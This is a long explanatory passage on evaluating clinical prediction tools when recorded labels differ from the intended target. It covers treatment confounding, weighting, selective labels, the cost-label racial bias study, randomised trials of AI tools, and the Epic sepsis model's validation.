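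The treated and untreated patients may not be comparable. If a share $r$ of the 80 treated patients would have deteriorated under ordinary care, group A's risk is $(10 + 80r)/100$. Nurses may have chosen the sickest patients for early treatment, in which case $r$ might be 70% and the risk 66%. Or they may have withheld it from patients too frail to benefit, leaving the untreated group sicker, in which case $r$ might be 30% and the risk 34%. The data alone allow any risk from 10% to 90%. Assuming that early treatment never causes deterioration raises the lower limit to 18%.

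Developers sometimes try to avoid this problem by adding treatment to the model as a feature and then entering "no treatment" for a new patient. Van Geloven and colleagues show how this fails with PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk. For one woman taking blood pressure tablets, it gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no tablets" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, although stopping the tablets is unlikely to lower her actual risk. The prediction probably falls because doctors prescribe the tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out.

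Using only untreated patients has the same flaw, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Ignoring treatment gives the risk under the usual care at the time, which was the problem in the pneumonia case. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has this problem too. A person can appear to be at low risk because similar people in the development data later started taking statins.

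### Weighting by the chance of treatment

The 50% estimate for group A uses the untreated patients to represent the treated ones. One in five patients in group A got ordinary care, so each of those patients counts as five. Everyone in group B got ordinary care, so each counts once. The weighted total is 10 × 5 + 20 = 70 deteriorations among 200 patients, compared with 38 in the records.

In general, the weight for patient $i$ is

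$$w_i = \frac{1}{P(\text{ordinary care}\mid x_i)}.$$

With many features, developers have to estimate this probability with a second model that predicts who gets treated. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, set out three conditions for the method to work:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients with the same recorded features, those who got early treatment must have the same risk under ordinary care as those who did not. This fails if nurses act on a worrying look that nobody writes down.
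- **Some untreated patients of every kind.** If staff had treated all 100 patients in group A, there would be nobody to weight.
- **A well-defined treatment.** The care that the untreated patients received must be the care named in the estimand. This fails if "ordinary care" meant different things on different wards.

The last condition shows that the ward tool's label is ambiguous. A precautionary transfer to intensive care currently counts as deterioration, but it is arguably a departure from ordinary care. To treat it as a departure, the developers would need to know why each patient was transferred.

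Weighting also reduces precision. Group A's 50% comes from only 20 patients, so its 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. It would be about 10 points if all 100 patients had received ordinary care.

### Sensitivity, calibration and AUC under ordinary care

Suppose a simple tool flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B. To find its sensitivity under ordinary care, the developers take the untreated patients who deteriorated and add up their weights:

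$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{total weight of those whom the tool flagged}}{\text{total weight of all of them}} = \frac{10\times5}{10\times5+20} \approx 71\%.$$

The other measures work similarly. The AUC compares pairs of patients, so each pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights.

| | All patients, recorded labels | Untreated patients only, unweighted | Untreated patients, weighted |
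|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 47% | 33% | 71% |
| Specificity | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 49% | 75% | 65% |
| AUC | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

A rival tool that flagged only group B would be 51% accurate against the labels, so a hospital would narrowly prefer it, even though it would be correct for only 35% of patients under ordinary care.

The middle column is misleading, even though every outcome in it occurred under ordinary care, because high-risk patients make up half of all patients but only a sixth of the untreated ones. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) reports the same problem in simulations, where testing only on people who had never started treatment made a model look better at ranking patients than it was and made accurate risk estimates look wrong.

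Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. A tool that predicts 18% for group A and 20% for group B is perfectly calibrated against the labels. But it predicts 38 deteriorations, whereas 70 would occur under ordinary care.

Boyer and colleagues show that these estimates are valid for any model, including one whose developers ignored treatment when building it. The ward developers could therefore evaluate their existing tool this way. Their test data would need to record who got extra treatment and why, even if the tool uses only a few vital signs.

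In one of Boyer and colleagues' simulations, the usual method of scoring models against recorded outcomes led to the wrong choice of model. The aim was to predict a numerical outcome for people who went untreated. Against recorded outcomes, a model that ignored treatment had an average squared error of 2.9, compared with 5.5 for a model that corrected for treatment. For untreated people, the true errors were 3.6 and 1.0, respectively, and the weighted estimates matched these values.

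The results were less clear with real data. Boyer and colleagues used records of 4,149 American adults to estimate how well two models would predict heart disease and stroke over ten years if nobody took statins. They compared weighting with two alternatives. One models outcomes in untreated people and applies the results to everybody. The other, a *doubly robust* method, combines this with weighting and works if either the outcome model or the weighting model is right.

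For the standard model, the average squared error was 0.069 against recorded outcomes and an estimated 0.086 to 0.109 without statins, depending on the method. The AUC rose from 0.710 to between 0.719 and 0.753, although the paper's text describes it as falling. The three methods should agree if their models are right, but their estimates differed by two to three standard errors, so at least one model was probably wrong.

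### Treatment that starts later

Ward staff can step in on any of the seven days. Keogh and van Geloven deal with this by following each patient only until their care departs from the stated plan, and giving more weight to similar patients who stay on it. If similar patients each have an 80% chance of remaining on ordinary care each day, one still on it after two days counts as 1/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.6 patients. The developers have to update these chances daily because nurses respond to the latest vital signs.

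Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant. They estimated each person's risk of dying, or being removed from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 11.7% with an immediate transplant and 54.1% with no transplant.

Performance also differed. The c-index is the share of comparable pairs in which the person whose outcome came first had the higher predicted risk. It was 0.749 for predictions of risk without a transplant but only 0.561 for predictions of risk with one, which is little better than chance. Someone allocating livers needs both predictions, because a high risk without a transplant does not show how much a transplant would help.

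### Patients without a label

Every ward patient has a label, even if it reflects the wrong care. In other settings, a past decision determines whether a patient has a label, and researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. For example, a tool that detects heart attacks from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, may have labels only for patients whom doctors sent for further tests. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links this problem to *verification bias*, which Begg and Greenes described for diagnostic tests in 1983.

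Suppose 100 patients have a normal ECG and another 100 have a slightly abnormal one. Of the patients with a normal ECG, doctors test only the ten with severe chest pain and find four heart attacks. They test all the patients with an abnormal ECG and find 20. Among tested patients, the risk is 40% with a normal ECG and 20% with an abnormal one. But if only one of the 90 untested patients is having a heart attack, the true risk with a normal ECG is 5%. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes this pattern, in which a normal ECG seems to indicate higher risk because doctors used other information to choose whom to test.

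Weighting by the ECG alone would count each tested patient with a normal ECG as ten patients, and the estimate would still be 40%. To correct it, the developers would need a record of which patients had chest pain, and some tested patients without chest pain. Using the reference standard on a random sample, as the FDA advises, avoids this problem because the investigators set each patient's chance of being tested.

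### Correcting for treatment and wrong records together

Hospital records can also be wrong about what happened under ordinary care. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) corrects for both problems at once. The formula for the risk under a given treatment is the same as the earlier one for prevalence. If the records wrongly show the outcome for a share $\alpha$ of patients without it and miss it for a share $\beta$ of patients with it, and the rate of positive labels is $q$, then the true risk is $(q-\alpha)/(1-\alpha-\beta)$.

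Suppose that, under ordinary care, $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 10%. Correcting the weighted positive rates of 50% and 20% gives true risks of 53% and 18%. Correcting the original, unweighted rates of 18% and 20% gives 15% and 18%. Group A still looks safer, so fixing the records alone does not remove the main error.

A proxy label's error rates can depend on treatment. Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed data on an algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients enrolled in a special care programme, cost wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those without it and missed 13% of those with it. Among patients outside the programme, the figures were 37% and 39%, so a single pair of error rates would be wrong for both groups. The differences are consistent with enrolled patients getting closer supervision, which costs more and leaves fewer problems unnoticed.

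Developers can work out $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if they know enough about the true risks. For example, if some patients have practically no risk and 5% of them still have a positive label, $\alpha$ is 5%. Developers could work out $\beta$ in the same way from a group certain to have the outcome.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data where they knew the truth. The table shows how often models trained in different ways were right, across five combinations of error rates:

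| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Corrects for neither problem | 47–56% |
| Uses perfect labels but ignores treatment | 60–62% |
| Corrects for treatment only | 51–75% |
| Corrects for both, with known error rates | 73–75% |
| Corrects for both, with estimated error rates | 65–69% |
| Learns directly from the true counterfactual outcomes | 77% |

Correcting for both problems helps most when the error rates are known, but they rarely are. In tests based on two real trials, some versions of the method did badly because they assumed that at least one person was certain to have the outcome, but in one of the trials the highest estimated risk was about 85%.

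### Recovery after cardiac arrest

A study of coma patients shows how much the handling of unknown outcomes can matter. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If doctors see no chance of the patient waking, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. A tool trained on these deaths may predict no recovery for similar patients. If doctors then withdraw life support, those patients die too, and the prediction appears correct.

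Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, examined records of 2,676 such patients from one American hospital. Recovery meant regaining the ability to follow spoken commands and leaving hospital alive. The outcome was known for 1,026 patients, and the other 1,650 (62%) had died after withdrawal of life support. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term "label indeterminacy" for cases like these, where some labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose a method for filling them in.

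They also had estimates from an international panel of 38 specialists, described in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025). The specialists reviewed patients who had died after life support was withdrawn and estimated their chance of recovery if it had continued, on a seven-point scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Three specialists gave estimates for each of 1,428 patients.

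Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models of the same type that differed only in how they handled unknown outcomes. They tested each model on held-out patients with known outcomes. They then counted how many of the patients who had died after withdrawal had a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when considering withdrawal.

| Handling of patients who died after withdrawal | AUC where outcomes are known | Share with a predicted chance of 1% or less where they are not |
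|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to similar patients with known outcomes | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use all three specialists' estimates separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Average the three estimates | 0.927 | 6.9% |
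| Use the most optimistic estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use estimates only if all three are above 1%, or none is | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Use estimates only if all three are 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with weighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

A developer could truthfully report an AUC of about 0.92 for any of the ten models, but the share of patients below the withdrawal threshold ranges from under 1% to over half across the models. For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

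Adjusting the threshold would not remove these conflicts, because the models also ranked patients differently. The model trained on the most optimistic estimates gave one patient a chance of over 70%, while the one that copied similar patients gave the same patient under 5%. For another patient, the same two models disagreed in the opposite direction. The models disagreed less about patients with known outcomes, so random differences between models can't explain all of the disagreement.

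Some of the spread comes from including extreme methods. Few researchers would defend the assumption that every withdrawal was correct as literally true, and it conflicts with copying similar patients in 202 of the 323 cases. Schoeffer and colleagues also converted each specialist's rating to the top of its range, so "small chance", meaning 5% to 10%, became 10%. This choice also looked reasonable, but it probably made the models trained on those ratings more optimistic, and an AUC on known outcomes could not test it.

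Weighting made little difference here, and its conditions did not hold. Some patients had such clear signs of brain damage that they had almost no chance of remaining on life support, so hardly any similar patients stayed on it who could be given more weight. Families also told doctors things that were not recorded in the data.

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy only where outcomes are known, and showing separately how much predictions for the other patients depend on the labelling method. Developers should also state why they chose a method, what it assumes and whether anyone has checked those assumptions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a similar approach, but for the unknown cases it measures how closely models agree with specialists' guesses.

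### Untestable assumptions and sensitivity analysis

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that causal assumptions connect counterfactual outcomes to observed data, though it accepts that they are sometimes untestable. Critics can object that these methods therefore replace an unobservable target with assumptions that nobody can check. But leaving the assumptions out amounts to assuming that the gap is zero, as with the uncertainty budget.

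This reply seems right, but stating an assumption does not make it true. Even if the developers of all ten cardiac-arrest models had stated their assumptions clearly, a doctor would still not have known which model to believe.

Some of the assumptions can also fail visibly. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built models of cardiovascular risk under different treatments from the records of 4 million people in the UK. Their final model's predictions were very well calibrated when they evaluated it by assuming that the treatment effects they had taken from published research were correct, but it looked miscalibrated when they used Keogh and van Geloven's weighting method.

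The second result was unreliable. A few people had very large weights, so the estimate depended on a small fraction of the data. When Sperrin and colleagues used the same assumptions to estimate the treatments' effects, the effects were the reverse of those found in trials, which suggests that the records lacked important reasons for treatment. Comparing estimated effects with trial results can therefore reveal confounding, but only for treatments that have been tested in trials.

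When an assumption can't be tested, developers can run a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation under different versions of the assumption. (This is unrelated to a test's sensitivity.) Sperrin and colleagues tried larger and smaller treatment effects, and the results across all patients barely changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because few patients were taking blood pressure drugs at the start (about 7% of the men and 8% of the women).

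Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let developers set limits on how wrong the comparability assumption could be. Let $\delta$ be the difference in risk between patients whose outcome under the stated conditions is unknown and similar patients for whom it is known. Then

$$\text{overall risk} = \text{risk where known} + \text{share unknown}\times\delta.$$

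For group A, this is 50% + 0.8$\delta$. The accuracy of the tool that flags group A changes with it:

| Difference $\delta$, in points | Group A's risk under ordinary care | Tool's sensitivity | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 18% | 47% | 49% |
| −37.5 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| −20 | 34% | 63% | 57% |
| 0 | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| +20 | 66% | 77% | 73% |

At −37.5 points, the two groups have equal risks and the tool is no better than the rival that flags group B. Rambachan and colleagues use the term "breakdown" level for the point at which a conclusion stops holding. In their own example, on bank loans, they calculate how much confounding would remove an apparent difference in a credit score's accuracy between richer and poorer applicants.

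Nurses can judge whether the patients they treated early were 37.5 percentage points less likely to deteriorate than those they left alone. This is hard to believe if they generally treated the patients who worried them most. The choice between the two tools is therefore fairly safe, but the accuracy figure is much less certain.

Differences in how often staff treat patients early can narrow the range of possible risks. Suppose patients like those in group A reach one of two teams more or less at random, and one team treats 80% of them early while the other treats 30%. Outcomes under ordinary care are then known for 70% of the second team's patients, so the range is 30 percentage points wide instead of 80, before sampling error.

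A report on the 200 patients could then read:

> We estimate that the tool classifies 65% of patients correctly (95% interval 53% to 77%). A classification is correct if it matches whether the patient would need intensive care or die within seven days under ordinary ward care, with checks every four hours and no early treatment. We assume that, within each risk group, patients who were treated early were otherwise comparable with patients who were not. The estimate would be 57% if the treated patients' risk under ordinary care were 20 percentage points lower than we assume, and 73% if it were 20 points higher. The result for high-risk patients depends on 20 people who received ordinary care.

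## Choosing a better label or measuring patient outcomes instead

Some researchers argue that developers should replace a badly chosen label instead of producing estimates that depend on untestable assumptions, because a caveat does not improve the tool's predictions. Others would run a trial to find out whether patients do better when staff use the tool, regardless of what its labels mean.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

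The best-known argument for replacing a label comes from a study of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the algorithm's use at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had access that outside researchers rarely get, to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later health records.

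The study compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. The algorithm scored each patient every year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically selected patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

If $R$ is the risk score and $H$ is the patient's health in the year the score refers to, a score means the same thing for both groups when

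$$E[H\mid R,\text{Black}] = E[H\mid R,\text{white}].$$

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

The cause was the label the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which was a patient's total medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking it against that label would have revealed little wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination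 and lower trust in the health system.

The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Training on different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their labels. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. "Avoidable" costs were those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

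| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the other two, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high in the last row as in the first. Even in the last row, it was well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used how healthy patients turned out to be, which no model can predict perfectly.

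Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health. This is some evidence that human judgement can't make up for a bad label, but it doesn't show that a caveat would fail, because seeing extra information about each patient, as the doctors did, is different from being warned that the score measured cost.

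The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable". Because the experiment used existing records, it showed that the scores changed but did not test whether anybody received better care.

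### What a better label leaves out

Replacing cost with illness reduces what Tal calls proxy bias but leaves the counterfactual gap, because recorded illness is not the illness that doctors would have found under equal care. A chronic condition usually enters the record after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients at the hospital averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.94 for white patients. If fewer visits led to fewer diagnoses, the new label still understates Black patients' needs. This error would not show up in the 84% figure, which also relies on recorded conditions.

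Treatment can distort the new label too. If the care programme had greatly improved participants' health, those patients would have looked low-risk, as asthmatics did in Pittsburgh. Obermeyer and colleagues ran extra analyses to rule out a large effect of this kind.

The hospital also wanted to find the patients who would *benefit* most from the programme. If $Y^0$ and $Y^1$ are a patient's outcomes without and with the programme, where 1 means a bad outcome, the benefit is

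$$P(Y^0=1\mid x)-P(Y^1=1\mid x).$$

No record contains this difference, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. But a patient with a very advanced illness may have great needs and still benefit little.

Supporters of label replacement can reply that a label does not have to match the target exactly. Tal makes a similar point about kitchen scales, which manufacturers calibrate against a metal weight rather than the physical constants that define the kilogram. This works because the relationship between the weight and the definition is stable and well known. Cost did not meet this condition, because its relationship to illness differed between Black and white patients. Recorded illness comes closer, and a large improvement is worth having even if some gap remains.

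Choosing the replacement label still takes evidence. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests whether a method called AEquity can identify the least biased of the same three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients. Such a method can only choose among recorded labels. If the only available label is flawed, changing the model's inputs may help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this approach. For example, distance from a hospital might predict a patient's spending much better than it predicts their illness, so leaving it out could bring the scores closer to need.

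The ward tool's developers could try to capture rescued patients by counting a sudden increase in treatment as deterioration. Suppose staff stepped up treatment for 60 patients with negative labels, of whom 20 would otherwise have deteriorated. The new label would correct 20 errors but introduce 40. It reduces errors overall only if more than half of such patients would have deteriorated without the extra treatment. A tool could also score well under the new label by predicting which patients nurses are worried about.

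### A trial of AI for chest X-rays

In a randomised trial, researchers form two similar groups at random, let staff use the tool in one, and compare average outcomes. Apart from chance differences, the other group shows what would have happened without the tool, so researchers don't need to know what would have happened to each patient under different care.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts. The AI product, qXR, marks possible abnormalities. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so they could read those first. A companion study, *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, notes that qXR had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests.

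Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients in the trial. The AI had marked something abnormal in 503 of them (90%), and staff reports had noted an abnormality in 472 (85%). Any abnormality counted, including an enlarged heart, so the 90% probably overstates how often the AI had detected the cancer itself.

Patients did not get a diagnosis noticeably sooner:

| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
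|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

After allowing for chance, the effect on time to diagnosis could be anything from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase. The stage of cancer at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. Woznitza and colleagues think hospitals lacked the capacity to read urgent X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays at once and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. A hospital could not have learned about these delays, or the AI's effect on time to diagnosis and cancer stage, from the AI's sensitivity.

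However, the trial tested only the reordering of the queue. Staff saw the AI's markings every day, so the trial does not show whether having the AI is better than not having it. In 53 of the patients with cancer, the AI had marked an abnormality but the staff report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both the AI and staff had found an abnormality. Following up more of the AI's findings might therefore help some patients, though it would also mean investigating many false alarms.

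### Better notes but similar outcomes in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a tool that used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to comment on a clinician's notes during a consultation. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool at 16 clinics, and analysed results for 9,347 patients.

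A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The panel also reviewed 2,000 consultations. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for their treatment plan, compared with officers without it.

Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range for the difference was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

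The tool may still have helped patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Officers fully followed only about a fifth of the serious warnings that the panel reviewed, and what an officer writes may make no difference to whether many patients recover. A hospital that saw only the panel's ratings would have had good reason to expect a larger effect.

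### Trial outcomes are labels too

Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions. Researchers telephoned patients and wrote summaries, and two physicians then decided whether each reported event counted as a treatment failure. The physicians did not know which group the patient was in, which protects the comparison from favouritism. But if they tended to overlook a certain kind of failure, the trial would undercount it. Agweyu and colleagues regard deaths and hospital admissions as more meaningful, but these were so rare that detecting a modest difference would have required more than 100,000 patients.

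Counting diagnoses can be even less informative. In the TRICORDER trial, researchers gave AI stethoscopes to a randomly chosen half of a group of British general practices. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports that the technology worked well but did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses. The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that the device had to do better than a doctor using an ordinary stethoscope. Even a clear increase in diagnoses would not have shown that patients lived longer or felt better.

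Breast screening shows why the choice of outcome matters. Suppose screening finds 60 cancers and another 20, called interval cancers, appear before the next appointment, giving a sensitivity of 75%. A tool that also finds 20 tumours that would never have caused harm raises sensitivity to 80%, but there are still 20 interval cancers and nobody benefits. The interval cancer rate was therefore a good choice of outcome for the trial of about 106,000 women reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the usual two readers, which was enough to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse. The accuracy results agreed with this finding, though interval cancers are still a stand-in for deaths and serious illness.

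A trial of the ward tool would face the same choice. Transfers to intensive care would be a poor outcome, because a useful tool might prompt staff to transfer patients earlier and more often. Deaths are better, but a trial needs many more patients to detect a change in them. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

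$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. A fall from 5% to 4% would require about 6,700 per group. If the hospital randomised whole wards, whose patients tend to resemble each other, it would need more. With the 50% allowance that Agweyu and colleagues used for a similar problem, the total is about 20,000. The accuracy test used 1,000.

Even a large trial can miss harm to a small group. Suppose a pneumonia tool prevents one death per 100 patients without asthma and causes five per 100 patients with it. If a tenth of patients have asthma, the tool prevents nine deaths and causes five among every 1,000 patients. The trial would show fewer deaths overall, and the researchers would discover the harm only if they analysed patients with asthma separately and had enrolled enough of them to detect it.

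Trials are also slow. Woznitza and colleagues included their first X-ray in July 2023 and published in March 2026. They kept the software unchanged throughout the trial. Agweyu and colleagues, who worked with one private network of urban clinics, describe their result as a benchmark for its time, since newer models are likely to do better.

Trials can be easier to run than this suggests. The English hospitals used routine records and randomised days, without asking each patient for consent. Results can also remain useful after the software changes. Woznitza and colleagues expect other chest X-ray tools to have just as little effect when hospitals use them to reorder the queue, because qXR already marked most cancers and the same delays would remain with a slightly more accurate tool. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on knowing the tool's accuracy.

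### What developers would still have to report

Developers who replace a label should report what the new label records, which alternatives they tried and how each choice changes who gets selected. The table of three training labels does this in a few lines, and it shows the most important difference between the models, which an overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

Researchers running a trial still need accuracy figures beforehand to justify using the tool on patients. If the trial finds no benefit, these figures help show whether the problem was the tool's output or what staff did with it. When developers update the software, they will usually have to test the new version against labels long before anyone can repeat the trial. The trial report should state the software version, the care used for comparison, the outcome, who judged the outcome and how staff responded to the tool.

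In a trial by Woznitza and colleagues, the AI had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78% for lung nodules, with expert review as the reference standard. These figures come only from the 28,261 X-rays on which the AI and the staff report disagreed about at least one finding, so they do not apply to all 93,326. The nodules marked by the AI counted as false positives against expert review in 5,783 of those cases, but doctors later diagnosed 150 lung cancers in this group (2.6%), compared with 0.7% where the AI and expert review both found no nodule. Some of the marked spots may have been unrelated to the cancer, but all 150 cases were treated as AI errors in calculating the specificity.

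## How far labels depart from targets in clinical tools

The gap between label and target matters only if it is large enough to change a reported figure or a decision. Sepsis is a good condition for examining this because no single test confirms it and official bodies have written several competing definitions. It is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States.

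Patients who meet one of these definitions of sepsis often don't meet another. *Defining Posttraumatic Sepsis for Population-Level Research* compares three methods on the same trauma patients. An automated search of clinical records found sepsis in 23% of them, billing codes in 17% and a national trauma registry in 4%. Overall agreement was low (kappa 0.16). The choice of definition also affects how deadly sepsis appears. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, 15.5% of patients who met Sepsis-3, the current international definition, died within 30 days, compared with 29.1% of patients with one particular group of diagnosis codes.

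### The 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The label was a billing code for sepsis, and Epic dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

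Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The model's AUC was 0.63. It flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

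Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the disagreement with Epic to definitions rather than a miscalculation by the company. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He objected that Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, although clinicians miss some cases. Billing codes also miss many cases. *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* cites a comparison in which explicit sepsis codes identified 32% of the patients who met Sepsis-3, and a broader set of codes identified 66%.

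### Was it the label or the hospital?

Epic and the Michigan team used different hospitals as well as different labels, so the label may not explain the whole drop of 0.13 to 0.20 in AUC. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, scored the original model against Sepsis-3 at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so a change of hospital alone can produce a difference this large.

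Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, but chance explained almost none of the variation between results, so that average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital.

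The timing of predictions matters at least as much. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. They kept the model, the patients and the definition of sepsis the same, and changed only which predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
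|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those made before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis, and the resulting alert would give a nurse no new information.

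Treatment inputs probably don't explain the entire fall. Any model has less information early in a stay, and the score of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

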